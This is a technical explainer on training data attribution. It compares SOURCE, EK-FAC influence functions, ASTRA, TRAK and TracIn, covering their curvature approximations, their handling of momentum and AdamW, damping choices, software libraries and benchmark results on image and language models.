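Let xⱼ be the eigenvectors of X and yᵢ those of Y. If the inputs a and the gradients d were statistically independent, the directions yᵢxⱼᵀ would be the eigenvectors of the layer's Gauss-Newton Hessian, and each curvature would be an eigenvalue of Y times an eigenvalue of X. An older method, K-FAC, uses exactly this approximation. EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors but measures the curvature along each one directly:

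σᵢⱼ = average of (yᵢ · d)² (xⱼ · a)².

The correction matters when inputs and gradients are related. Suppose (xⱼ · a)² is 1.9 and (yᵢ · d)² is 0.1 for half of the examples, and these values are swapped for the other half. Both quantities average 1, so K-FAC, which multiplies the two averages, estimates a curvature of 1. Their product is 0.19 for every example, so the corrected curvature is 0.19.

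One of GPT-2's feed-forward layers has 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, so about 2.4 million weights. Its full Hessian would have 5.6 trillion entries. EK-FAC stores a 768 × 768 matrix, a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix and one curvature per weight, or 12.4 million numbers in total. This is still about five times the size of the layer, and Bergson, an attribution library by Quirke and colleagues, divides the matrices among several processors to make them fit.

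The explicit eigenvectors also make the matrix exponential easy to compute. If U is the layer's part of the query gradient, arranged as a matrix with the same shape as W, then its component along yᵢxⱼᵀ is yᵢᵀUxⱼ, and two matrix multiplications give all the components at once. Multiplying each component by exp(−ηKσᵢⱼ) and then reversing the two multiplications applies the segment Jacobian. Without the eigenvectors, one could apply I − ηH to the query gradient K times, but a segment of 1,000 steps would require 1,000 Hessian-vector products for each query.

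EK-FAC still makes two approximations that more data cannot correct. It derives the eigenvectors from the independence assumption, and it ignores all curvature that links different layers. In SOURCE, a displacement in one layer therefore cannot spread to another, whereas in real training a change in an early layer alters the inputs of later layers and so their gradients. For convolutional layers, which are common in image networks, EK-FAC also assumes that the gradients at different positions in an image are uncorrelated and that the statistics are the same at every position. Wang and colleagues found that EK-FAC did worse on such networks.

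### Averaging the curvature over checkpoints

A segment with two checkpoints has two Hessians, and their eigenvectors generally differ. Adding the two EK-FAC approximations would give a matrix without a simple eigendecomposition, so its exponential would take much more computation. Bae and colleagues avoid this by using one set of eigenvectors for the whole segment.

SOURCE passes the training data through each checkpoint to compute the matrices X and Y, averages each matrix over the checkpoints, and takes the eigenvectors of the two averages. It then measures the curvature σᵢⱼ along these shared directions at every checkpoint and averages the results.

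The second stage removes an error that the first would introduce. Suppose that along one direction the average squared input is 1 at the first checkpoint and 4 at the second, while the average squared gradient falls from 1 to 0.04. If inputs and gradients are independent at each checkpoint, the curvatures are 1 and 0.16, with an average of 0.58. Multiplying the averaged inputs by the averaged gradients gives 2.5 × 0.52 = 1.3, more than twice the true average, because it combines the large gradients of one checkpoint with the large inputs of the other. The second stage gives 0.58 because it measures the curvature at each checkpoint before averaging.

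The shared eigenvectors are a compromise, and they fit worse if the directions of high curvature rotate during the segment. Using more checkpoints from the same segment would improve the estimate of the average Hessian, but the average still wouldn't show the rotation.

### Momentum

With momentum β, the optimiser keeps a running sum v of past gradients. At each step it replaces v with βv plus the new gradient, then moves the parameters by −ηv. Each gradient is therefore applied with step size η at first, then βη, β²η and so on. These step sizes add up to η/(1 − β), which is 10η at the usual β = 0.9. Bae and colleagues use η/(1 − β) in place of η in every SOURCE formula.

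The replacement assumes that every gradient has had its full effect by the end of training. The last few gradients have not, and in a flat direction the missing movement equals about β/(1 − β) steps, or nine steps at β = 0.9. This hardly matters for the handwritten-digit classifiers that Wang and colleagues trained, where each segment lasted 640 steps. Their CIFAR-10 image network trained for only 150 steps, so each of its three segments lasted 50. If an example's gradient and the learning rate are constant in the last segment, SOURCE overestimates the example's contribution from that segment in a flat direction by about 22%.

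Momentum also limits how quickly training can erase an earlier displacement. However high the curvature, each step multiplies the displacement by at least √β on average, which is about 0.95 when β = 0.9. For a curvature of 1 and a listed learning rate of 0.1, SOURCE's exponential multiplies it by 0.37 per step. After ten steps, the real displacement is still roughly 0.6 of its original size, while SOURCE predicts almost none. After a hundred steps, less than 1% is left, so the error matters only in short segments.

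### The shortcut for AdamW

Adam and AdamW divide each weight's step by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. The preconditioner P is therefore a diagonal matrix with one positive number p for each weight, and the segment Jacobian is exp(−ηKPH). Adam's momentum is a weighted average of gradients, not a sum, so the learning rate needs no factor of 1/(1 − β).

The matrix PH is not symmetric, but one can rewrite its exponential in terms of a matrix that is:

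exp(−ηKPH) = P^½ exp(−ηKM) P^−½, where M = P^½HP^½.

This form would be easy to compute from the eigenvectors of M, but EK-FAC provides the eigenvectors of H. Because P scales every weight by a different amount, M lacks the product structure that made the eigenvectors of H easy to compute. For the GPT-2 layer above, finding the eigenvectors of M would require decomposing the matrix with 5.6 trillion entries.

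Bae and colleagues use a shortcut. They replace H with a diagonal matrix D inside the exponential but keep EK-FAC for the inverse:

S ≈ exp(−ηKPD) and r ≈ (1/N) (I − exp(−ηKPD)) H⁻¹ g.

Each entry of D is the curvature along a single weight, and computing these entries along with the corrected curvatures takes little extra work. The exponential then acts on each weight separately. The two matrices in r no longer commute, so the backward pass must multiply u by the diagonal factor before applying H⁻¹.

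The shortcut can fail badly in flat directions. In the exact formula, the factor 1 − exp(−ηKpσ) shrinks along with σ, which keeps the quotient bounded when it is divided by σ. With the shortcut, the σ in this factor and the σ in the divisor come from different approximations, which can disagree.

For example, two weights could have the same p, with ηKp = 10. The curvature is 1 when both weights move together and 0.001 when they move in opposite directions. Moving either weight alone involves both directions equally, so both diagonal entries of D are 0.5005, and the exponential uses this value even along the flat direction. The table shows the results for a gradient of 1 in each direction, without the factor 1/N.

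| Direction | Quantity | Exact preconditioned formula | AdamW shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature 1 | S | 0.00005 | 0.007 |
| Curvature 1 | r | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Curvature 1 | Total over three segments | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Curvature 0.001 | S | 0.99 | 0.007 |
| Curvature 0.001 | r | 9.95 | 993 |
| Curvature 0.001 | Total over three segments | 29.6 | 1,000 |

In the flat direction, the shortcut makes each segment's contribution about a hundred times too large and removes nearly all of what earlier segments contributed. The total of 1,000 is what an undamped influence function would give for the last segment alone, so SOURCE no longer accounts for unfinished training in this direction.

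The shortcut works well when a flat direction consists of a single weight, because the diagonal entry then equals the true curvature. But a layer's inputs are usually correlated, so most flat directions are combinations of many weights. EK-FAC exists largely because a diagonal matrix represents such combinations poorly. It would be worth checking how much of SOURCE's advantage over influence functions remains when this shortcut is used on models trained with AdamW.

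Damping the inverse would correct part of the error. Adding 1/(ηKp) = 0.1 to the curvature of 0.001 reduces r in the flat direction to about 9.8, close to the exact 9.95. Damping does not correct S, so the total over three segments would be 9.9 instead of the exact 29.6.

### Averaging parameters or projecting gradients

Bae and colleagues also describe a faster variant, Fast-SOURCE, which averages the parameters of each segment's checkpoints and computes the Hessian and gradients once per segment, at that average. With six checkpoints in three segments, this halves the number of EK-FAC fits and passes over the training data.

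The gradient at the average parameters equals the average gradient only if the gradient is a linear function of the parameters, as it is for a quadratic loss. For the loss θ⁴/4, the gradient is θ³ and the curvature is 3θ². Checkpoints at θ = 1 and θ = 3 have an average gradient of 14 and an average curvature of 15, but at the midpoint θ = 2 the gradient is 8 and the curvature is 12. The variant is therefore safest when the checkpoints in a segment are close together. In Bae and colleagues' tests, it was generally less accurate than full SOURCE but more accurate than influence functions.

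Another proposal replaces EK-FAC with the random projections used in TRAK, which makes the average Hessian small enough to decompose exactly. All segments must use the same random matrix so that a displacement from one segment keeps the same coordinates in the next.

Projection is useful when there are many queries, because one can store the compressed training gradients and reuse them. For 50,000 examples, three segments and 4,096 numbers per gradient, the averaged gradients take about 2.5 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. With EK-FAC and no stored gradients, one has to compute all the training gradients again for each new batch of queries.

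However, a random projection mixes sharp and flat directions, which causes a similar problem to the AdamW shortcut. For example, one compressed coordinate might combine a direction of curvature 1 and one of curvature 0.001 in equal parts. With ηK = 10, the exponential of the combined curvature is 0.007, although half of the displacement in that coordinate should remain. Projections preserve the dot products between gradients fairly well, but SOURCE also requires the separate curvatures. A larger projection would reduce the mixing but require more storage.

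### Refining the estimate with ASTRA

EK-FAC is a fixed approximation, so further computation does not make it more accurate. An iterative solver can approach the exact inverse-Hessian-vector product, but it converges slowly in flat directions. Wang and colleagues combine the two in ASTRA (EKFAC-Accelerated Neumann Series Iterations for Training Data Attribution).

Let E be the EK-FAC approximation and G the Gauss-Newton Hessian it approximates. To solve (G + λI)x = v, ASTRA starts from the EK-FAC solution x = (E + λI)⁻¹v and repeats the update

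x ← x − α (E + λI)⁻¹ [(G + λI)x − v].

The term in square brackets is the remaining error in the equation. Computing it requires only the product of G with a vector, which ASTRA estimates on a fresh batch of training examples at each iteration, without EK-FAC's assumptions. Multiplying by (E + λI)⁻¹ then makes the solver converge at similar speeds in sharp and flat directions. E affects how quickly the solver converges but not the solution it converges to.

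For example, let λ = 0.1 and v = 1, and suppose the true curvature is 0.1 but EK-FAC estimates 0.4. The starting value is 1/0.5 = 2, and the correct solution is 1/0.2 = 5. With α = 0.5, each iteration removes a fifth of the error, so x moves from 2 to 2.6, then to 3.08, and reaches 4.68 after ten iterations.

SOURCE needs a matrix exponential as well as an inverse, so Wang and colleagues first replace the segment contribution with its close relative, the damped inverse:

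r ≈ (1/N) (G + λI)⁻¹ g, with λ = 1/(ηK).

ASTRA-SOURCE then works backwards through the segments, as SOURCE does.

1. Average the parameters of each segment's checkpoints and fit EK-FAC for each segment.
2. Set u to the query gradient at the end of training and begin with the last segment.
3. Run ASTRA to solve (G + λI)w = u, with the G and λ of that segment.
4. Take the dot product of w with each training example's average gradient and add it to the example's score.
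5. Replace u with Su, using EK-FAC for the exponential, and go back one segment.

Wang and colleagues kept EK-FAC for S because they found no evidence that a better S improved the scores, although a better r did. For the average Hessian, they considered using all the checkpoints in a segment, using only a few, or averaging the parameters. They compared using a few checkpoints with averaging the parameters in a few settings, found no meaningful difference, and chose averaging, which avoids loading several checkpoints at once.

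Even a fully converged solver does not reproduce SOURCE exactly, because the damped inverse is up to 23% smaller than SOURCE's contribution at intermediate curvatures. ASTRA does remove EK-FAC's error in the inverse. That error was evidently the larger problem for most of the models tested, since ASTRA-SOURCE usually predicted the results of retraining better than SOURCE with EK-FAC alone.

Each query requires one solution per segment. With three segments and 200 iterations per solution, a query takes 600 iterations. GPT-2 used 300 iterations per solution, or 900 per query. On the handwritten digits, each iteration used 256 images, so one query processed 153,600 images, or 25 passes over the training set of 6,144, compared with 20 passes to train the model. For GPT-2, each iteration used 8 sequences, and one query took about one and a half passes over the data. The solutions for different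 segments can run in parallel because the vectors u depend only on the EK-FAC exponentials.

The number of iterations alone does not guarantee convergence. On the digits, Wang and colleagues list α = 0.1λ, or about 0.0005, with a momentum of 0.9, and they halve α every 50 iterations. If these settings are as listed, 200 iterations remove only about a fifth of the error in a direction where EK-FAC makes the damped curvature twice too large. In a separate test of the solver's speed, they used α = 0.01 without momentum, which would remove 63% of the error. The GPT-2 settings would remove nearly all of it. When reimplementing the method, it is therefore safer to monitor the error term in square brackets than to only copy the iteration count.

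With AdamW, the damping also needs to account for the optimizer's preconditioner. In the GPT-2 experiment, the learning rate was 0.00003 and each segment had 582 steps, so 1/(ηK) is about 57. For the influence functions in the same experiment, Wang and colleagues used a damping of 0.011, which they derived from SOURCE. The two values agree if Adam's preconditioner has a typical size of about 5,200, which corresponds to gradients of about 0.0002 per weight. Leaving out the preconditioner would make the damping thousands of times too large and reduce the scores to little more than dot products of gradients.

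### Software

Bae and colleagues planned to release their code in Kronfluence, a library for computing influence functions with EK-FAC. When Quirke and colleagues compared attribution libraries in June 2026, Kronfluence still had no SOURCE implementation, but their own library, Bergson, had one.

| Library | SOURCE | EK-FAC influence functions | Other relevant methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergson | Yes | Yes | Exact unrolling with MAGIC |
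| Kronfluence | No | Yes | None |
| dattri | No | Yes | Data value embedding and iterative solvers |

On a single machine with eight GPUs, Bergson and Kronfluence each completed EK-FAC attribution for models with up to 14 billion parameters, and dattri for models with up to 0.77 billion. These figures are for influence functions at one checkpoint, and SOURCE repeats the work for several.

In Bergson, the command `bergson approxunrolling` runs the whole SOURCE procedure on saved checkpoints. EleutherAI's *Influence Functions & Preconditioners*, part of the library's documentation, lists separate commands for fitting K-FAC, EK-FAC and other Hessian approximations, and for supplying the state of an Adam optimiser. The October 2026 release by Quirke and colleagues supports SOURCE for models trained with Adam and adds ASTRA for influence functions. Its version of ASTRA uses conjugate gradients,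 a solver that calculates its own step sizes. Wang and colleagues avoided this solver because it works poorly with the noise from small batches. The release's accuracy rankings include SOURCE and ASTRA but not ASTRA-SOURCE.

For a model trained with AdamW, SOURCE needs the running averages of squared gradients at each checkpoint as well as the weights. P depends on these averages, but developers rarely publish them with their models. EleutherAI released them for its GPT-2 run, along with the six checkpoints, the EK-FAC matrices for each segment and the SOURCE scores for 481 queries. Someone writing a new implementation can check both intermediate results and final scores against EleutherAI's.

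## Accuracy when the model is trained close to convergence

Influence functions assume that training has reached a minimum, so Bae and colleagues expected them to perform about as well as SOURCE when a model has trained for a long time on a fixed dataset. But on nine such tasks, SOURCE predicted the results of retraining more accurately than influence functions when both used a single training run. Some of that advantage may come from the settings Bae and colleagues chose for the influence functions, rather than from the way SOURCE follows training.

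The tasks range from small regression networks to GPT-2.

| Training data | Model | Measurement | Models retrained per subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete and Parkinsons (regression) | Small fully connected network | Absolute error | 100 |
| MNIST and FashionMNIST, about a tenth of each | Small fully connected network | Margin | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-9, a convolutional network | Margin | 20 |
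| SST-2, QNLI and RTE (text classification) | BERT, a pretrained language model | Margin | 5 |
| WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles) | GPT-2 | Loss | 5 |

The margin is the log-odds of the correct class. For each task, Bae and colleagues drew 100 random subsets of the training data, retrained the model on each one, and computed the LDS of each method. SOURCE used six checkpoints in three equal segments, and TracIn also used six. TRAK and the EK-FAC influence functions used only the final model. They also tested a version of each method that combined the scores from ten training runs with different seeds.

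These models were close to convergence only in sharply curved directions. The FashionMNIST network trained for 20 passes through the data, and its learning rates, summed over all steps and adjusted for momentum, total about 576. Directions with a curvature below about 1/576, or 0.002, therefore had not converged by the end of training, so SOURCE still had some unfinished training to account for.

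### Scores on FashionMNIST and the other tasks

Bae and colleagues give exact scores for FashionMNIST, where they also tested methods that would have taken too much computation elsewhere.

| Method | LDS, one model | LDS, ten models |
|---|---|---|
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| SOURCE with averaged parameters | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Influence functions | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| HYDRA | 0.16 | 0.17 |
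| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Representation similarity | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Downsampling | not applicable | 0.11 |

Representation similarity compares the activations of two examples in the network's last hidden layer. The 95% confidence intervals extend at most 0.03 to either side of these scores, so the choice of subsets does not explain SOURCE's lead. The intervals do not account for variation between training runs, which could affect the single-model scores.

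HYDRA uses the parameters from every training step but no Hessian, and it scored about half as high as influence functions, which use the Hessian of only the final model. Curvature evidently helped more on this task than a complete record of the training run. SOURCE uses curvature along with a rough record of the run.

Downsampling estimates influence by training 512 models on random halves of the data and comparing the average outcome with and without each example. Its low score is unsurprising, because 512 outcomes are too few to estimate the separate effects of about 6,000 images accurately. Even if the effects were additive and retraining involved no randomness, sampling error would limit the correlation to about 0.28.

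On the other tasks, SOURCE again had the highest LDS with one model. With ten models, it had the highest on every task except CIFAR-10. SOURCE used the AdamW shortcut on all four BERT and GPT-2 tasks. The shortcut can be very inaccurate in flat directions, so it is reassuring that SOURCE still had the highest LDS on these tasks. Bae and colleagues had no TRAK implementation for language modelling, and exact unrolling of a model as large as GPT-2 became practical only later, with MAGIC.

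### Why TRAK needs an ensemble

Moving from one model to ten more than tripled TRAK's score on FashionMNIST. It raised the score of influence functions by half and that of SOURCE by 15%, and hardly changed TracIn or HYDRA. A simple model helps to interpret these differences. Suppose that each run's predictions consist of a part that all runs share and independent noise, and that the noise has q times the variance of the shared part. Averaging n runs divides the noise variance by n, so the LDS becomes

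L/√(1 + q/n),

where L is the score that an unlimited number of runs would reach. The two scores for each method determine both q and L.

| Method | Noise relative to shared part, q | Estimated LDS with unlimited models, L |
|---|---|---|
| SOURCE | 0.4 | 0.54 |
| Influence functions | 1.6 | 0.48 |
| TracIn | 0.1 | 0.21 |

By this estimate, ensembling would eventually shrink the gap between SOURCE and influence functions from 0.16 to about 0.06. With a single model, influence functions trail SOURCE largely because they are less stable. SOURCE probably gains some stability by averaging gradients and curvature over six checkpoints. Nearly all of TracIn's errors recur in every run, so averaging over runs cannot remove them.

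TRAK has no entry in the table because its score rose by a factor of 3.25, slightly above √10 (about 3.16), the maximum possible under the model for ten runs. An increase of √10 would mean that a single run's predictions are almost entirely noise. The small excess could easily come from rounding, or from TRAK's different ensemble, in which each model is trained on half of the data. Either way, TRAK's score was probably still rising at ten models, so 0.26 understates what a larger ensemble could achieve.

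Random projection is one source of this noise, because each projection loses different information about the gradients. The size of the projection may have increased the noise. Bae and colleagues compressed each FashionMNIST gradient to 4,096 numbers but had only about 6,000 training images. A matrix built from so few examples per dimension has some very small eigenvalues, and TRAK inverts it without damping, which magnifies the noise in the directions with small eigenvalues.

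Wang and colleagues tried eight projection sizes between 128 and 20,480 for TRAK on 3,072 CIFAR-10 images, and 512 worked best. Bae and colleagues had used 20,480 on CIFAR-10. The best size depends on the amount of training data, so the two choices aren't directly comparable, but tuning the projection size might have raised TRAK's single-model scores considerably.

SOURCE's advantage is clearest when only one training run exists, as is usual for a large model. On FashionMNIST, it scored 0.46 with a single model, about the same as the 0.45 that influence functions reached with ten separately trained models.

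### One segment or three

Bae and colleagues also tested SOURCE with the whole run as a single segment. This version could be effective, although three segments usually gave a higher LDS. A single segment limits the weight of flat directions, but it cannot account for later training erasing the effects of earlier gradients.

Splitting training into segments can change which of two examples ranks higher. In the FashionMNIST run, each of the three segments has ηK = 192, so along a direction with curvature 0.1, an example's effect from one segment almost disappears during the next. Suppose an easy image has average gradients of 3, 2 and 1 in the three segments, while a hard image has 1.5 throughout. Without the factor 1/N, a single segment averages the gradients over all of training and gives contributions of 20 for the easy image and 15 for the hard one. Three segments give 10 and 15, because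 only the last gradient still matters. The hard image should rank higher, because the model is still learning from it at the end.

### Removing half the data or a single example

SOURCE kept its advantage when the subsets contained other fractions of the training data, but the LDS of every method fell sharply when each subset left out just one example.

If the effects of individual examples are additive, random halves of a dataset with N examples produce outcomes whose spread is √N/2 times the spread of the single-example effects, a factor of 39 for the 6,144 FashionMNIST images. Averaging over seeds reduces noise only by the square root of the number of runs, so leave-one-out retraining would need roughly 1,500 times as many models per subset to be as reliable as retraining on random halves. With ten models per subset, the measured leave-one-out outcomes are mostly noise, which no method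 can predict.

Results for linear models support this explanation. Bae and colleagues solved linear regression on the concrete data and logistic regression on a diabetes dataset exactly, so retraining involved no random seeds. Influence functions predicted the outcomes well for every subset size, including subsets that left out a single example. They were more accurate when the subsets left out fewer examples, because linear extrapolation works better for smaller changes. The collapse in neural networks therefore reflects noise in retraining more than failures of the attribution methods.

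### Removing examples until a prediction flips

The LDS uses random subsets, but someone investigating a prediction usually wants to find the few training examples most responsible for it. Bae and colleagues used the following steps to test directly whether attribution methods find those examples.

1. Train on all the data with five seeds, and choose 100 test examples that all five models classify correctly.
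2. For each test example, remove the k training examples that an attribution method scores as most helpful to the correct prediction.
3. Retrain with three seeds, and check whether the models now misclassify the test example on average.
4. If they do not, repeat with a larger k, up to six values in total.

The result for each k is the fraction of the 100 test examples that have flipped at that k or a smaller one. Testing one method on one task can require retraining up to 1,800 models. The baseline removes random training examples of the same class as the test example, so comparing a method with it shows whether the method does more than pick out the right class.

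On FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and RTE, removing the examples that SOURCE ranked highest flipped more predictions than removing those chosen by the other methods. SOURCE's lead was even larger for models with short or staged training. The largest removals were about 300 images on FashionMNIST, 1,000 on CIFAR-10 and 100 sentence pairs on RTE.

The CIFAR-10 result is notable because SOURCE did not have the highest ten-model LDS there. The two tests can disagree because they depend on different parts of a ranking. Wang and colleagues point out that one badly inflated score can ruin an LDS, because the LDS adds up the scores of thousands of examples.

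Suppose a method scores every example perfectly except for one irrelevant example, which it gives a score large enough to outweigh all the others combined. The method would then rank the subsets first by whether they include that example, and would order them correctly only within each half. This would reduce the LDS from 1 to about 0.5. In the flipping test, the same mistake would waste one removal out of hundreds.

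In the flipping test, a test example that has flipped counts as flipped for every larger k, so random variation between retrained models has up to six chances to produce a flip. Requiring all five original models to classify the example correctly does exclude the most borderline cases, and the same rules apply to all methods. The test also doesn't measure the influence of harmful examples, or the many small influences that matter when someone removes a large part of a dataset. It is good evidence for using SOURCE to trace particular predictions, but weaker evidence about SOURCE's scores as a whole.

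### Giving influence functions suitable damping

The main comparison may be unfair to influence functions. Bae and colleagues gave them a damping of only 10⁻⁸, to be consistent with TRAK, which uses none. SOURCE, however, already gets the equivalent of damping from the length of training.

The training objective was another reason to use more damping in the influence functions. The FashionMNIST network was trained with a weight decay of 0.001, which adds 0.001 to the objective's curvature in every direction. EK-FAC approximates only the curvature of the loss, so it misses this addition, which is 100,000 times the damping used.

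The omission affects the two methods very differently. The table shows the weight each method gives to a direction where the loss has a curvature of 0.00001, assuming the curvature and the example's gradient stay constant throughout the FashionMNIST run. Only the first row includes weight decay.

| Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|
| SOURCE formula with weight decay included | 437 |
| SOURCE | 574 |
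| Influence function with damping 10⁻⁸ | 99,900 |
| Influence function with damping 0.0052 | 192 |

SOURCE is about 30% too high, while the nearly undamped influence function is too high by a factor of more than 200. The final scores are affected less, because gradients usually have only small components in such flat directions. But any error in those components, or in EK-FAC's estimates of small curvatures, gets a very large weight.

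The last row uses the damping that Wang and colleagues derived from SOURCE for the same network. It makes the weight slightly less than half of what it should be, which is a much smaller error. They also used SOURCE's damping for influence functions when they compared the LDS of different methods, so those results allow a fairer comparison. However, they show each method's scores only in a chart. They analyze the gain from a better solver and don't give a number for how much of SOURCE's lead over influence functions remains at equal damping.

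Indirect evidence suggests that SOURCE's lead over influence functions would be smaller. With matching damping, influence functions closely resemble SOURCE with one segment. When Wang and colleagues computed damped influence functions accurately, they got an LDS of around 0.5 for a single model in many settings. This is slightly higher than the 0.46 SOURCE got on FashionMNIST in the earlier experiments.

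Those two numbers come from different benchmarks, however. Wang and colleagues retrained 50 models per subset on the image tasks, while the earlier work retrained 10 for FashionMNIST. Retraining more models per subset is enough to raise the LDS. If seeds contribute five times as much variance to a single model's outcome as the choice of subset does, going from 10 models to 50 would raise a score of 0.46 to 0.54 with the same attribution method.

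SOURCE's lead of 0.16 on FashionMNIST therefore probably comes from both sensible damping and averaging over training. A user who already has influence functions with well-chosen damping would probably gain less by switching to SOURCE.

### Solver accuracy and convolutional networks

Influence functions can also be inaccurate because EK-FAC only approximates the Hessian. Wang and colleagues measured this error separately by comparing influence functions computed with EK-FAC alone and with ASTRA, which uses EK-FAC to speed up an iterative solver. Both versions used the same trained networks and damping, and differed only in the accuracy of the inverse-Hessian-vector product. Any violation of the convergence assumption therefore affected both equally.

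ASTRA raised the LDS in almost all settings, and ensembling often brought it to about 0.6. The improvement was largest for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, where the ensembled score rose from 0.25 to 0.6. EK-FAC makes extra assumptions about convolutional layers, and these evidently reduced accuracy more than anything else ASTRA corrected.

This probably also explains the CIFAR-10 exception in the earlier experiments. SOURCE uses EK-FAC for both the segment Jacobian and the segment contribution, so an inaccurate curvature estimate affects every term of the chained sum, and following the training run more closely can't correct that error. TRAK avoids the convolutional assumptions because it works with compressed gradients.

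The gain on CIFAR-10 is more striking because the solver may not have converged. The listed settings are 200 iterations with a momentum of 0.9 and a step size that starts at 0.00014 and halves every 50 iterations. With these settings, the solver would remove only about 12% of the error in a direction where EK-FAC's damped curvature is roughly right, but about 73% where it is ten times too small. If the settings are as listed, most of the improvement came from reducing influence that EK-FAC had greatly exaggerated.

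The choice of damping also affects how much a better solver can help. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* gives a formula for the error that remains when a simple iterative solver stops early. After T steps of size α, the fraction left in a direction with curvature σ is

(1 − α(σ + λ))ᵀ,

where λ is the damping. With 200 steps of size 0.1, a perfectly flat direction keeps 13% of its error if the damping is 0.1, but 90% if it is 0.0052.

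Wang and colleagues found the same interaction between damping and solver accuracy. ASTRA's advantage over a plain iterative solver was larger at a damping of 0.0001 than at the higher values they normally used. ASTRA was also easier to tune, since a step size of 0.01 worked best on all four tasks in their speed test, while the plain solver's best step size ranged from 0.01 to 1.

Whether solver error or the convergence assumption matters more depends on the network. On CIFAR-10, correcting the solver added 0.35 to the ensembled LDS without relaxing the convergence assumption. On FashionMNIST, SOURCE's lead over ensembled influence functions was 0.08, including the benefit of better damping. The tasks differ, but the contrast is large enough to suggest improving the curvature estimate before adding segments when studying a convolutional network.

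On FashionMNIST, the randomness of training seems to have been a bigger obstacle than either. A more accurate solver helped much more after ensembling than before, so Wang and colleagues suggested that differences between training runs were the main limitation there. Averaging over several trained models can remove this randomness. SOURCE is most useful to someone who has only one trained model and must rely on its checkpoints.

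Another error would remain even with an exact solver and a fully converged model. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) addresses the inaccuracy of influence functions in high dimensions, which affects even logistic regression. In linear regression, the error arises because the true effect of removing an example is the influence-function estimate divided by 1 − h, where h measures how strongly the example determines the model's prediction for that example. If the model predicts the mean of the training set 1, 2, 3 and 10, every number has h = 1/4, so the estimated change in the mean from removing 10 is −1.5, and dividing it by 3/4 gives the correct change of −2.

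The average of h is the number of parameters divided by the number of examples, so a regression with 500 parameters and 1,000 examples has an average of 0.5. Influence functions then underestimate a typical example's effect by half. This would not change the LDS if h were the same for every example, but unusual examples tend to have a higher h, so their influence is underestimated the most. Rubinstein and Hopkins found that rescaled scores gave significantly better predictions on a range of real datasets. SOURCE has the same error because it also extrapolates linearly.

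## Accuracy when training stops early or the data change

Influence functions assume that the final parameters are the best fit to all the training data. This is far from true when a model trains for only a few passes, or trains on a second dataset after the first. Bae and colleagues designed SOURCE for these two situations, and in their tests of both, it predicted the results of retraining better than the other methods did. SOURCE with one training run typically had a higher LDS than the other methods had with ten. The scores appear only in a chart, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the differences. The other methods were also weaker than they could have been, because the influence functions had almost no damping and treated the two datasets as one.

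### Three passes over noisy data

For the first test, Bae and colleagues corrupted two datasets from their main benchmark. They replaced 30% of the concrete-strength targets with random numbers with the same mean and variance as the real ones, and gave 30% of the FashionMNIST images random labels. They then trained each network for 3 passes through the data instead of 20. Stopping early makes sense with noisy labels because a network that trains longer starts to memorise the wrong ones. SOURCE and TracIn each used three checkpoints, one from the end of each pass.

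SOURCE had the highest LDS on both tasks. Influence functions scored below TracIn, though they had scored above it in the main benchmark.

The short training run can explain this reversal. The noisy FashionMNIST run had 288 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, so ηK was 28.8 after adjusting for momentum, a twentieth of its value in the main benchmark. Directions with curvature below about 0.035 were still far from converged when training stopped. The table shows the weight each method gives to directions of different curvature, assuming an example's gradient stays constant during the run. TracIn's weights are scaled to be correct in perfectly flat directions.

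| Curvature σ | SOURCE, one segment | Undamped influence function | TracIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 28.8 |
| 0.1 | 9.44 | 10 | 28.8 |
| 0.01 | 25.0 | 100 | 28.8 |
| 0.001 | 28.4 | 1,000 | 28.8 |

TracIn is badly wrong only in sharply curved directions, and a network usually has few of those. Most directions are flat enough for TracIn to be roughly right after a short run. The influence function is the better approximation after a long run, because training has then converged along many more directions.

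This test was harder for SOURCE for two reasons. SOURCE used its usual three segments but had only one checkpoint for each, at the segment's end, so its averages included nothing from the start of training. The wrong labels also make the Gauss-Newton Hessian less accurate.

The LDS also adds a mismatch, because retraining for three passes on half of the data takes half as many steps and leaves the retrained models even further from convergence than the model under study. In a direction with curvature 0.01, SOURCE gives a weight of 25.0, while a weight of 13.4 would suit the retrained models. An undamped influence function gives 100. Exact unrolling of the original run would have the same mismatch as SOURCE.

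These two tasks cannot show how much of the change in ranking comes from stopping early, because the shorter runs also had noisier labels. On FashionMNIST, Bae and colleagues also used a third of the earlier learning rate and much less weight decay.

### Linear models isolate the effect of stopping early

Bae and colleagues also trained the linear and logistic regressions on the concrete and diabetes data for three passes of gradient descent, instead of solving them exactly. SOURCE, with a single segment, had a higher LDS than influence functions and TracIn for every subset size. They then varied the number of passes while leaving out 10% of the data, retraining the models for each number of passes. The gap between SOURCE and influence functions was largest after a few passes and shrank as training continued.

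This is a cleaner test because linear models remove most of the other reasons why influence functions fail:

- The loss is convex, so retraining cannot end near a different, separate minimum.
- The curvature is never negative, and in linear regression it is the same at every step.
- The Gauss-Newton Hessian equals the true Hessian, because the outputs are linear in the parameters.

Leaving out only 10% of the data also limits the error that both SOURCE and influence functions incur from linear extrapolation, and makes the retraining runs nearly as long as the original. The main remaining difference is that influence functions assume training has finished. The gap between the methods closed with more training, as it should if that assumption causes it.

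The ranking of the methods can change with training length, as a small example shows. Suppose a linear regression has curvature 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another. Gradients in linear regression tend to grow with the square root of the curvature, so the training examples in this example have independent random gradients, typically of size 1 in the sharp direction and 0.1 in the flat one. The query's gradients are 1 and 0.1. If each example's gradient stays constant, SOURCE gives the exact unrolled effect. The table shows how well the other methods' scores correlate with that effect.

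| ηK | Undamped influence function | TracIn | Influence function with damping 1/(ηK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

TracIn starts ahead of the undamped influence function and ends well behind it, the same reversal as in the two neural-network tests. The last column, which matters more for judging SOURCE, shows that an influence function with damping matched to the length of training is almost perfectly accurate throughout, even though it uses only one checkpoint.

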